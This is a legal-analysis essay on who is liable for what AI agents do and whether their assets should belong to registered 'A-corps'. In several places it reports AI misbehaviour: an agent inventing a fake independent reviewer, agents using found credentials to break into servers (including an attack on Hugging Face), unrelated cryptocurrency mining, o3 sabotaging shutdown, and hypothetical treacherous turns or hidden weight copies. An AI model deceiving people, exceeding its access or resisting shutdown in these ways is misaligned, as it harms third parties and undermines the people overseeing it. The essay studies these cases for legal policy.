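The invented reviewer is the only one on this list that belongs wholly to the agent, but it looked like another independent person to anyone reading the GitHub discussion.

Hiring people can also add to what an agent holds. YeckehZaare found that 241 of the 779 task listings, or 31%, asked workers to prove their identity, and 289 asked for photographs. An agent that hired this way could end up with strangers' identity documents in its mailbox, where they would remain long after the tasks were done.

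### Who hired the photographer?

Software has no legal standing, so it can't be a party to a contract. JURIST points out that the contract must belong to somebody, and that the candidates are the developer, the account's owner and the platform. In the shop's case, the photographer's contract is fairly clearly with the owner, who set up the agent to make arrangements for the shop. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, already recognises contracts formed between a person and a program acting for somebody else. It is harder to say whether the owner is bound if the agent hires a second photographer against instructions.

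A marketplace worker may have a valid contract with someone they can't find. A researcher who co-wrote the February study tried a job on RentAHuman that involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application and never paid. The site holds payments in escrow until the work is done, but that didn't help the researcher, who had done the work before getting the job.

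The worker might also count as an employee. Courts in several countries still disagree about whether drivers who work through apps are employees, and JURIST argues that the more exactly software dictates a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. Andon Labs avoided the problem by employing Luna's staff itself. Employers' liability for what their workers do is a separate matter.

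Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit a wrong without knowing it. If someone hands a courier a parcel of stolen goods and says it contains books, the courier normally lacks the guilty knowledge the crime requires, and the law treats the sender as the offender. Lawyers call such a courier an "innocent agent". But a courier who guesses the truth and carries on may be guilty too.

Using an AI agent as an intermediary doesn't excuse a sender who planned the crime, because the sender still caused and intended it. Liability is harder to assign when the owner asked for something lawful and the agent arranged on its own for a courier to carry stolen goods. The courier didn't know the goods were stolen, the owner didn't intend a crime, and the software can't be a defendant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of AI agents, lists liability for an agent's unlawful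 instructions among the questions that still need research.

The July incident raises the same problem, though it involved no courier. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that whether the agent understood it was dealing with real people may affect what its operators should have foreseen, but doesn't by itself settle legal intent. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, the government department that oversees the institute, whether anyone had contacted the police about possible Computer Misuse Act offences. The Cabinet Office did not immediately answer.

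## Who is liable for what an agent does with its accounts?

The shop's owner still has $900 of phone cases that nobody wanted. The agent can't be a party to a contract, so the supplier has to collect from a person or a company. Several bodies of law can determine which one. Each relies on a different link between the agent and the people around it, so the system's boundary is different under each.

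### Who pays for the phone cases?

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a program like the shop agent is an *electronic agent*, which a person uses to start an action or answer a message without anyone reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody on either side knows about it. The phone case supplier therefore has a contract with the shop's owner, even though the owner was asleep when it was formed.

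The people who drafted the act in 1999 treated an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is normally responsible for the results. They thought programs might one day act autonomously and left the courts to adapt the definition.

The act often lets a person cancel after making an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if the program gave no chance to correct the error. That rule does not excuse the mistake here, because the owner's own agent made it.

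Contract law sometimes releases a buyer who made a mistake if the seller knew about it. Singapore's highest court applied this rule to software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold digital coins at about 250 times the market price, and the trading platform reversed the sales. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He hadn't known that anyone would be buying by mistake, so the court ruled against the platform. This test is harder to apply to an agent whose orders nobody wrote in advance.

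A company also can't easily disown its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount later. Another page of the website ruled this out. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer, which a British Columbia tribunal understood as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded the passenger C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The decision is consistent with the US act, but it is a small-claims ruling that binds no other court, and it was based on negligent misrepresentation rather than contract.

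Both rules usually make the account holder liable, but having one's name on the account isn't enough. Under the US act, a message binds a person only if it was that person's act. If the shop agent used a stolen login to order 400 candles in another shop's name, the other shop wouldn't owe anything.

### Was the agent doing its job?

Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer has forbidden the conduct. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a competitor's bus anyway and overturned it. The company had to pay because he was doing its work, though in a forbidden way. An employer generally isn't liable if the employee was on a private errand.

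If courts applied this to agents, an owner's liability would depend on whether the agent was doing its assigned task. A sub-agent that gets into a stranger's server to look up prices is still comparing prices, so an instruction not to use other people's keys wouldn't protect the owner. ROME's cryptocurrency mining had nothing to do with its assigned tasks and looks more like an employee's private errand. The result is awkward because the further an agent strays from its task, the less likely it is that anyone has to pay damages.

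In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) points out a technical obstacle. An employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a *tort*, a wrong that the victim can sue over. Software has no legal duties to breach, so it can't commit a tort. O'Keefe would give AI agents duties, though not necessarily rights. The alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law.

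O'Keefe expects that comparison to break down as agents do things no human can, such as delegating work to copies of themselves. Courts may also need a rule for when several instances of one model count as a single actor. But in many cases an agent will do something a human assistant could also do, such as finding a key and using it to get into someone's server.

### What should the owner have expected?

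Negligence law asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Skipping a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

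Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the shop agent does $12,000 of damage with a key it has found. The expected loss is $120 a year. Under the formula, the owner should have used a $30 setting that would prevent the damage, but didn't have to buy a $500 monitoring service. The probability, P, is hard to estimate because the public incident reports don't show how many runs went well.

What counts as foreseeable changes as people learn more. In 2024, a company that sold agents could have argued that nobody expected one to use a stranger's credentials. That argument has been much weaker since the Hugging Face intrusion, though the owner of a candle shop might still make it. An owner who sets no spending limit, like the operator in the DN42 case, would also struggle to argue that a large bill was unforeseeable. Choosing not to check what the agent can access doesn't help the owner, because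 the standard is what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

Some victims may still have nobody to claim from. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) describes an "accountability gap" that opens when the law requires control, foreseeability or fault and no person or company meets that requirement. In one example, from German contract law, if a software agent breaks a contract and its operator can show they personally violated no obligation, the other party bears the loss.

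### When does an agent leave its maker's control?

Product liability closes part of that gap, because the maker of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm the defect causes, and the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

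The directive's most important idea for agents is the *manufacturer's control*. A manufacturer has control in either of two situations:

- it adds or connects a component, or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to somebody else doing so;
- it is able to supply software updates, directly or through another company.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected digital service within its control. A company that updates its agent every few weeks therefore can't rely on how the agent behaved when it was sold. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn or gain new features. The directive's explanatory notes add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour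 remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

It is less clear whether the agent's accounts count as components. A component can be intangible and need only be connected to the product, so a mail service that the manufacturer builds into the agent could count. But under the same notes, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection just by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. A key that the agent picked up from a forwarded email would therefore fall outside the manufacturer's control.

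The manufacturer might be liable for what the agent did with the password, no matter who controlled that password, because a harness that lets a model use any password it finds may itself be defective.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Rebuilding the shop agent to drive a warehouse's forklifts would probably count as a substantial modification, because it creates a danger the original maker had no reason to assess. Putting another $2,000 in the agent's wallet probably wouldn't.

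The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. It wouldn't help the owner with the phone cases, and it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which is a company. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over AI on the basis of fault, but the European Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after this year's incidents with agents.

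American law varies by state, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill reproduced by congress.wiki, would let people sue AI developers over defective designs. A claimant would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks "at the time of sale or distribution". This test suits an appliance better than an agent that is given accounts months after it is sold.

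### Can a customer let an agent into Amazon?

Hacking law is the most direct test of an agent's credentials because it deals with who got into a computer. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. The customer agrees to this, but Amazon objects and sued Perplexity in November 2025.

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains the leading precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that in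 March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of Amazon's systems.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. It decided that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using agents. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case went back to the trial court.

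A customer's permission is therefore enough for now to protect Perplexity from this claim, but this depends on how its assistant works. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's machine and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court said a more autonomous agent, or one that contacts the website directly, might lead to a different result.

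OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse work from cloud computers that those companies provide, so the ruling may not protect OpenAI or Meta. Under this law, the boundary may depend on whose computer sends the request. None of the five tests of what belongs to a system is based on that.

The customers may also face lawsuits. The court noted that Amazon can still set terms for its own users, and it left other claims against Perplexity open. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments published with McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now sue the customers instead. He also expects courts to look closely at how much an AI company helps its users, with no clear point at which the company becomes the one responsible.

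### Laws against blaming the AI

Legislators have started to rule out the defence that Air Canada tried. Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make defendants automatically liable, because they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another company was more at fault.

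The proposed federal SAFE AI Act would go further and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This draws the system's boundary around the model, whoever owns the accounts it used. It could cover an agent that strays far from its task, which employers' liability handles badly. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasised civil penalties, which normally go to the government. A right to sue would do more for a victim. The bill is still only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

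There are competing proposals for assigning liability. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers civilly and criminally liable when agents hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to fights over who pays.

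### The beekeeper's server

Suppose the shop agent has its price-comparing sub-agent, which runs on another company's model, look for cheaper beeswax. The sub-agent finds a key in some public code and uses it to get into the server of a beekeeper who sells wax. While copying the price list, it runs a badly written command that deletes two years of the beekeeper's orders. Recovering them costs $12,000. Everyone is in California, and nobody at the shop or the AI companies has heard of the beekeeper.

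| Who the beekeeper could sue | Ground | Likely defence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's owner | Negligence; employers' liability, if a court extends it to software | The owner couldn't have foreseen it | What limits the owner set, and what warnings came with the agent |
| The company that sells the shop agent | Negligence, or a defective design that lets sub-agents use any key they find | The other company's model used the key | What the main agent told the sub-agent, and whether the harness checked the key |
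| The company behind the sub-agent's model | Negligence in training or testing, or a defective component | It sold a general-purpose model and had no say in this job | What the model read and wrote before using the key, and any earlier reports of similar behaviour |
| Whoever published the key | Negligence | The sub-agent had no right to use it | Who posted the key, and when |

If the beekeeper posted the key, a court could reduce the award. Hacking law fits the case badly because it requires that a person intentionally gained access. If the sub-agent is only a tool, the obvious candidate is the owner, but the owner was asleep and had asked only for cheaper wax. The Hawley–Murphy bill seems aimed at cases like this.

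The new EU directive wouldn't cover the loss if the case arose in Austria, because the beekeeper used the orders for business. A hobbyist who lost two years of private hive records could claim compensation. The court could order the AI companies to disclose evidence and presume the product defective if they refused.

The beekeeper first has to find out whom to sue. The server's log shows a login with a valid key from an address at a cloud company. A Californian can sue defendants whose names are unknown and ask the court to order the cloud company to identify its customer. That might lead to the company running the sub-agent, then to the shop agent and its owner, but each step depends on somebody having kept a record. The owner's ledger would list the sub-agent but not the key it found.

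### One maker or several?

Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that current rules are designed for a single agent from an identifiable maker. When a main agent chooses specialists from other companies as it works, no person has chosen the combination. Product law's rules for components are written for cases where a manufacturer picked the parts in advance. Employers' liability requires a principal who authorised the work, and here one agent authorised another. The victim could sue all the companies as joint wrongdoers but would need to show what each contributed, and most systems don't record what agents pass to each other.

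One reply is that courts have long dealt with groups of wrongdoers. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it, so California's Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless that hunter could show that the other had done it. California also lets a victim collect an entire financial loss from any one of several liable defendants, who then has to pursue the others for their shares. The beekeeper therefore wouldn't have to divide the $12,000 among the defendants.

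AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so on a plain reading, when several companies are involved, they all lose the autonomy defence. This also seems to answer Srinivasan's objection that the law doesn't specify which company loses it.

The objection about evidence is harder to answer. *Summers* helped a man who could identify both hunters and prove they had been careless. The beekeeper doesn't know which AI companies were involved and can't prove that they were careless. Srinivasan would require a log of every handover between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Existing law could probably handle the beekeeper's claim if that log existed. Otherwise, even a generous rule about shared fault might not help, because the beekeeper may be unable to identify a company to sue.

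Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can prove otherwise. This would give the beekeeper one company to pursue, and that company is well placed to keep the logs. But it may be a startup with little money that built its agent on a much larger company's model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, argues that large developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can hardly test or fix the model. It proposes making the developers of the most powerful systems pay without proof of negligence or a defect, but only for catastrophic harm, so the beekeeper's $12,000 wouldn't qualify.

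## Should an agent's assets belong to a legal person?

The beekeeper lost $12,000 and may never find out whom to sue. Suppose the shop agent's wallet, cloud account and contracts had belonged to a registered company instead of the shop's owner. Once the beekeeper had identified that company, a court could look up what it owned and order it to pay. The legal boundary of the system would also be clearer, because the system would include whatever the company owned. But if the company owned only the $2,000 in the wallet, the beekeeper would still lose at least $10,000.

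### What a legal person can do

A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to have rights and duties of its own. Living people, companies, cities and, in India, some temple idols all qualify. A legal person doesn't have to be conscious or have every right that people have. Legal personhood consists of separate powers, and the three that matter most for an agent are owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued. A company has all three but can't vote or marry.

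A company also keeps its assets separate from its owner's, which lawyers call *asset partitioning*. This protects each from the other's creditors. Suppose the owner puts the $2,000 into a company and lets the agent run it. If the owner then stops paying a mortgage, the bank may be able to take the owner's shares in the company, but it can't take the money in the company's wallet. If the company doesn't pay the candle supplier, the supplier can take the $2,000 but not the owner's house. Most of the dispute over AI companies is about this second protection, called *limited liability*.

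### From the slave's fund to the "electronic person"

Roman law partitioned assets without creating a new legal person. A slave could not own property, but a master could let a slave run a business with a fund called the *peculium*, which the master still owned. Creditors of the business could sue the master, usually for no more than the fund contained plus anything the master had gained from the deal. A master who had ordered the deal owed the full amount.

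The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum raised the question for AI in a 1992 article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. One of his test cases was an AI serving as a trustee, managing property for somebody else. Solum argued that the AI could carry insurance, in response to the objection that a program couldn't compensate anyone for its mistakes.

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. They argued that the proposal overrated what robots could do, and that a company is a poor model for a robot because a company always has people directing it. By 2020, the Parliament had decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

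Shawn Bayern, another American legal scholar, had already argued that a company might not need people to own or run it. A founder could set up a limited liability company (LLC), write an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, but a founder could try it without a new law.

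### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents. In its opening story, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and has a group of cheap, freely available models examine nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the models that examined the routers have stopped running, and nobody can trace the AI agent that approved the connection.

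Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need to identify AIs in two ways. *Thin identity* ties each act to a human principal, much as a bank's identity checks tie each payment to a person. *Thick identity* picks out the AI actor itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty can affect what that actor does. They think thin identity isn't enough because people can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have dropped it, rather than relying on suing Walmart.

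Their example of identical twins shows why the penalty has to reach the right actor. Whenever Anna or Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything and give Betty her money before a court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one in the second, so the boundary has to follow their goals. This is close to the shared goals test, which gave the best reason to treat OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face as one system.

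### A company owned by people and run by AIs

The proposed company is called an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp. People own it, AIs run it, and it can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. For the shop, it would work roughly like this:

1. The owner registers an A-corp. A public registry gives it a unique number and records its owner and its public key. If the owner sells it, the sale takes effect only once the registry has recorded it.
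2. The owner transfers the wallet and the cloud account to the A-corp and gives its master key to the main agent.
3. The main agent issues narrower tokens to its sub-agents. The mail sorter's token might allow it only to read messages, and the price comparer's might allow purchases of up to $100.
4. When the agent orders candles, it presents a digital certificate signed with its key. The supplier checks it against the registry, which can also list how much this agent may spend and until when.
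5. If the bill goes unpaid, the supplier sues the A-corp and collects from its assets.

The law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. A certified act would always be the A-corp's, even if a sub-agent had gone against the main agent's wishes or strayed far from its task. An ordinary employer can argue that an employee was on a private errand, but an A-corp couldn't, because the AIs inside it would have no legal identity of their own.

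Arbel and colleagues expect suppliers and lenders to prefer dealing with A-corps, but don't think this preference will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, some agents will lie about who they are, and some businesses will prefer not to know. They would therefore eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and require businesses to check the agents' certificates. A supplier wouldn't normally learn the owner's name. A milder version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance and health care.

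Certificates are better suited to purchases than to break-ins. The sub-agent got into the beekeeper's server with a key it had found and had no reason to present a certificate, so the server's log would show the same unexplained login as before. An A-corp would help indirectly, because the cloud company would have checked a certificate before renting out the machine the login came from. The beekeeper would still need a court order to get that record, but the record would lead to a registered owner.

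### Would an A-corp look after its money?

Thick identity is the more ambitious part of the proposal, and it depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the *resource constraint thesis*. An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and it can't run without computing power. If AIs hold their resources through A-corps, a court that takes an A-corp's money also reduces their ability to achieve their goals. This can deter an agent even if it feels no fear, as long as it plans well enough to avoid losing the resources it needs.

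They argue that the same pressure would sort AIs into coherent units in two ways. The first is through incentives. An agent that shares the master key with an AI that has other goals could lose everything, so it will share the key only with AIs it trusts to have the same goals. Suppose one instance of Claude is supposed to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the other look up car prices but not spend anything. The Copenhagen instance has a reason to accept this limit, because it can't book any flight without an A-corp's resources.

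The second is selection, which operates when the key holder trusts the wrong AI. The two instances would each rush to spend the money on their own trip, and the A-corp would go broke. Over time, the A-corps that survived would be those whose AIs worked toward the same goals. Outsiders would not need to know how many AIs were in an A-corp or what each one wanted.

The argument from incentives works best for an agent with a long-term goal. The shop's nightly instance runs for an hour or so, while a lawsuit might take eighteen months. If the instance's only goal is to complete tonight's order, losing the A-corp's money next year would not frustrate that goal. The owner could give it a longer-term goal, such as keeping the shop in business, but then the discipline would come partly from the owner's instructions.

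Arbel and colleagues have built an interactive simulation that lets readers change the legal payoffs and see how language models respond. It can show that models react to a penalty they have just been told about, but not that an agent busy with something else will think of the penalty unprompted. Some agents are careless even when the loss is immediate, like those in *Agent Money Benchmark* that paid twice for the same data.

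It is also unclear whether an AI would treat the A-corp's survival as its own. Arbel and colleagues cite a test by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that no other copy of them would ever run. This is some evidence that the fate of other copies affects a model's behaviour, but it concerns shutdown, not debt. Arbel and colleagues accept that an instance might care about its own survival as well as the A-corp's.

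Selection doesn't depend on what any AI cares about, but it favors A-corps that stay solvent, whether or not they obey the law. An A-corp that breaks into servers and never gets caught will do better than an honest competitor. Selection also works only if some A-corps fail, and each one that fails may leave behind people it can't pay.

### Resources outside the company

Threatening to seize an A-corp's assets can deter its agents only if they depend on those assets. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials and a container that belonged to a Modal customer. None of that would have belonged to an A-corp, so a court couldn't have deterred the agents this way.

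Arbel and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an agent copies its weights to a hidden location. They compare the copy to DNA in a test tube, since it can't do anything until somebody runs it. Running it requires computing power, and they expect sellers of computing power to prefer A-corps as customers because they can sue an A-corp.

But sellers who are paid before delivery, as they are with x402, have little need to take anyone to court. The proposal therefore relies on a legal duty for cloud companies to check certificates. It does little about stolen machines, because an agent that takes over somebody's smart oven doesn't need a seller.

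The argument is stronger for copies inside an A-corp. Each copy uses computing power that the original could have used, so an agent has a reason not to make copies it doesn't need.

An agent can also move money out of its A-corp. Under existing law, a creditor can often undo a transfer that a debtor made to avoid paying, but on a blockchain only the recipient can send the money back. If the shop's A-corp is likely to lose a lawsuit and the agent moves the A-corp's $2,000 into a wallet whose key only the agent's software holds, the beekeeper could win in court and still collect nothing.

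### What if it can't pay?

An A-corp can't lose more than it has. Suppose a shortcut would gain it G dollars. If D is the damage the shortcut causes, A is the value of the A-corp's assets and p is the probability that it will have to pay, the threat of a lawsuit deters the shortcut only if

G < p × min(D, A)

where min(D, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Say that breaking into the beekeeper's server saves $1,500 on wax and causes $12,000 of damage, and that there is a 50% chance of having to pay. An A-corp with $2,000 expects to lose $1,000, so the shortcut is worth it. An A-corp with at least $12,000 expects to lose $6,000, so it isn't. The same agent with the same goal behaves differently depending on how much money the owner has left in the company.

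Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability as the starting point, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They point out that owners would still be liable for wrongful acts they directed and for negligently creating a harmful AI. Courts could also "pierce the veil" and make owners pay the company's debts, as they sometimes do when a company has far too little money for its business, when its owners mix its money with their own, or when it is a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be strict about such abuses, and they would accept full liability for owners if it proves necessary.

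A court may not make an owner pay just because the company has too little money, though. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. Carlton held shares in ten companies, each of which owned two taxis and carried only the minimum insurance. The pedestrian argued that this was a fraud on the public, but New York's highest court ruled that dividing a fleet among thinly insured companies did not by itself make Carlton personally liable. Somebody with ten agents could likewise set up ten A-corps with $2,000 each. Arbel and colleagues think registration and capital costs would discourage this, but that depends on how high the costs are.

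Compulsory insurance seems better than relying on courts after a loss. If the shop's A-corp had to carry $100,000 of cover, the beekeeper could collect in full, and the insurer would have a reason to ask about spending limits and stray keys before setting a price.

The owner can also take money out legally. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But if the owner regularly empties the account, the agent has little reason to protect the balance, so the threat of losing it has little effect.

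### Companies made for crime

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), an article on companies that no human controls. Because nobody can put an algorithm in prison, LoPucki expected such companies to have their greatest advantage over human competitors in crime and terrorism. An algorithm could also do business and build up wealth under a company's name without revealing that it was an algorithm. LoPucki supported banning such companies but thought a ban would be very hard to enforce. Companies can move quickly to a more lenient state or country, governments compete to register them, and American states often don't know who controls the companies they create.

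Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp would have a publicly identified owner, and that governments could require certificates at chokepoints such as access to American markets and computing power. A company that moved abroad to avoid the rules would still need to buy servers.

This answers LoPucki's worry about A-corps, but a criminal could instead hide behind an ordinary LLC run by an AI. Delaware asks for little more than the name and address of a company's registered agent to form an LLC, and companies created in the United States are currently exempt from federal rules on reporting their real owners. A-corps would therefore work as intended only if the law also stopped unregistered AI agents from using ordinary companies.

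Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a different objection in 2017, that people would use AI legal persons to shield themselves from liability. They pointed to the International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. When it ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the governments. British courts ruled that the debts belonged to the council alone because it was a separate legal person, even though the governments had directed it.

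The A-corp is designed partly to avoid this, because the registry identifies the owner. But the Tin Council's creditors knew which governments were behind it and still couldn't make them pay. Under limited liability, an A-corp's creditors could be in the same position.

### Giving money to an AI that might turn on people

An AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to do what it likes, which AI safety researchers call a *treacherous turn*. Owning property could help it gain that power sooner. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that it had better do so through accounts that a court can see and seize. A legal way to earn and spend money also gives the AI more to lose by going rogue. They add that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping it, because they too would benefit from trade and stable laws.

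The first two replies work only if the AI doesn't expect to win. Seizing assets is useful against a company that is slowly going wrong, but an AI waiting for the right moment could move its money first. The third reply assumes that AIs with something to lose would side with the law. Few of OpenAI's agents seem to have refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but they had no property to protect, so they aren't a fair test of that assumption.

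A slower danger is *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence because AIs come to do most of the work and control most of the wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that somebody will get the profits from automation anyway, and that without A-corps it may be the few companies that own the best AI. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Taxes might distort AIs' behaviour less than people's, since an AI may have no leisure to choose instead of work. Voters could also keep AIs out of critical sectors, or limit an A-corp's size according to its record.

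These replies assume that voters stay in charge, but wealthy companies already influence politics. Since 2010, the US Supreme Court has protected companies' right to spend money on elections. A legislature that created A-corps would have to decide whether to give them that right. The right would be hard to withhold if A-corps counted as ordinary corporations, and easier to withhold if the law listed each of their powers separately.

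### Granting some powers and not others

Because these powers can be granted separately, the law can let an agent do business without letting it own anything. Some legal scholars have proposed a modern version of the Roman fund, such as Ugo Pagallo's "digital peculium". The owner would set aside money for a robot's dealings, and people who dealt with it could normally claim no more than that amount. German scholars, including Gunther Teubner and Jan-Erik Schirmer, have proposed *partial legal capacity*. A software agent could make contracts on its user's behalf without becoming a full legal person, and the user would be liable for its wrongs much as an employer is for an employee's.

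| | Can the agent's side own property? | Whose contract is it? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, as in current US law | No | The user's | Whoever was at fault, if anyone |
| Digital peculium | No, the owner keeps the fund | The owner's | The fund, and the owner in some cases |
| Partial legal capacity | No | The user's | The user, much as an employer would |
| A-corp | Yes, through the company | The A-corp's | The A-corp, and its owners in some cases |

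Partial legal capacity would help the beekeeper most. Software can't commit a tort, which is an obstacle to employers' liability. Partial legal capacity would remove that obstacle, and the shop's owner would owe the whole $12,000. The owner would prefer the digital peculium, which would limit many losses to $2,000.

A shop owner can already get much of this protection by setting up an ordinary company and letting the agent work for it. An A-corp adds the registry, the certificates and management by AIs alone. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human. The registry and the certificates seem useful whether humans or AIs are in charge, and a legislature could adopt them while still requiring a human director.

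### Bans, blockchain companies and Argentina's bill

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a "person" in 2023, and Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. These laws wouldn't necessarily stop a state from creating A-corps, since the legal person would be the company rather than the AIs running it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AIs from owning property or serving as company managers, which would rule out A-corps.

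Other states have passed laws that allow for companies run by software. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, often by a vote using digital tokens. Wyoming lets a DAO register as a kind of LLC, and Tennessee has a similar law. As passed in 2021, Wyoming's law accepted a DAO managed by an algorithm only if somebody could update its programs, which would exclude unchangeable code like Tornado Cash's pools.

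Arbel and colleagues cite these laws as evidence that a company can run on secure software instead of human managers. They wouldn't put A-corps on a blockchain, because blockchains let people act anonymously and without the state, while A-corps are meant to do the opposite.

Members of a DAO that doesn't register may be personally liable for its debts. After thieves stole about $55 million from users of bZx, a lending service, some of the victims sued the DAO behind it. In 2023, a federal judge in California let them argue that holders of its voting tokens were partners, each of whom could owe the whole debt. People who jointly run an agent without setting up a company could face the same claim.

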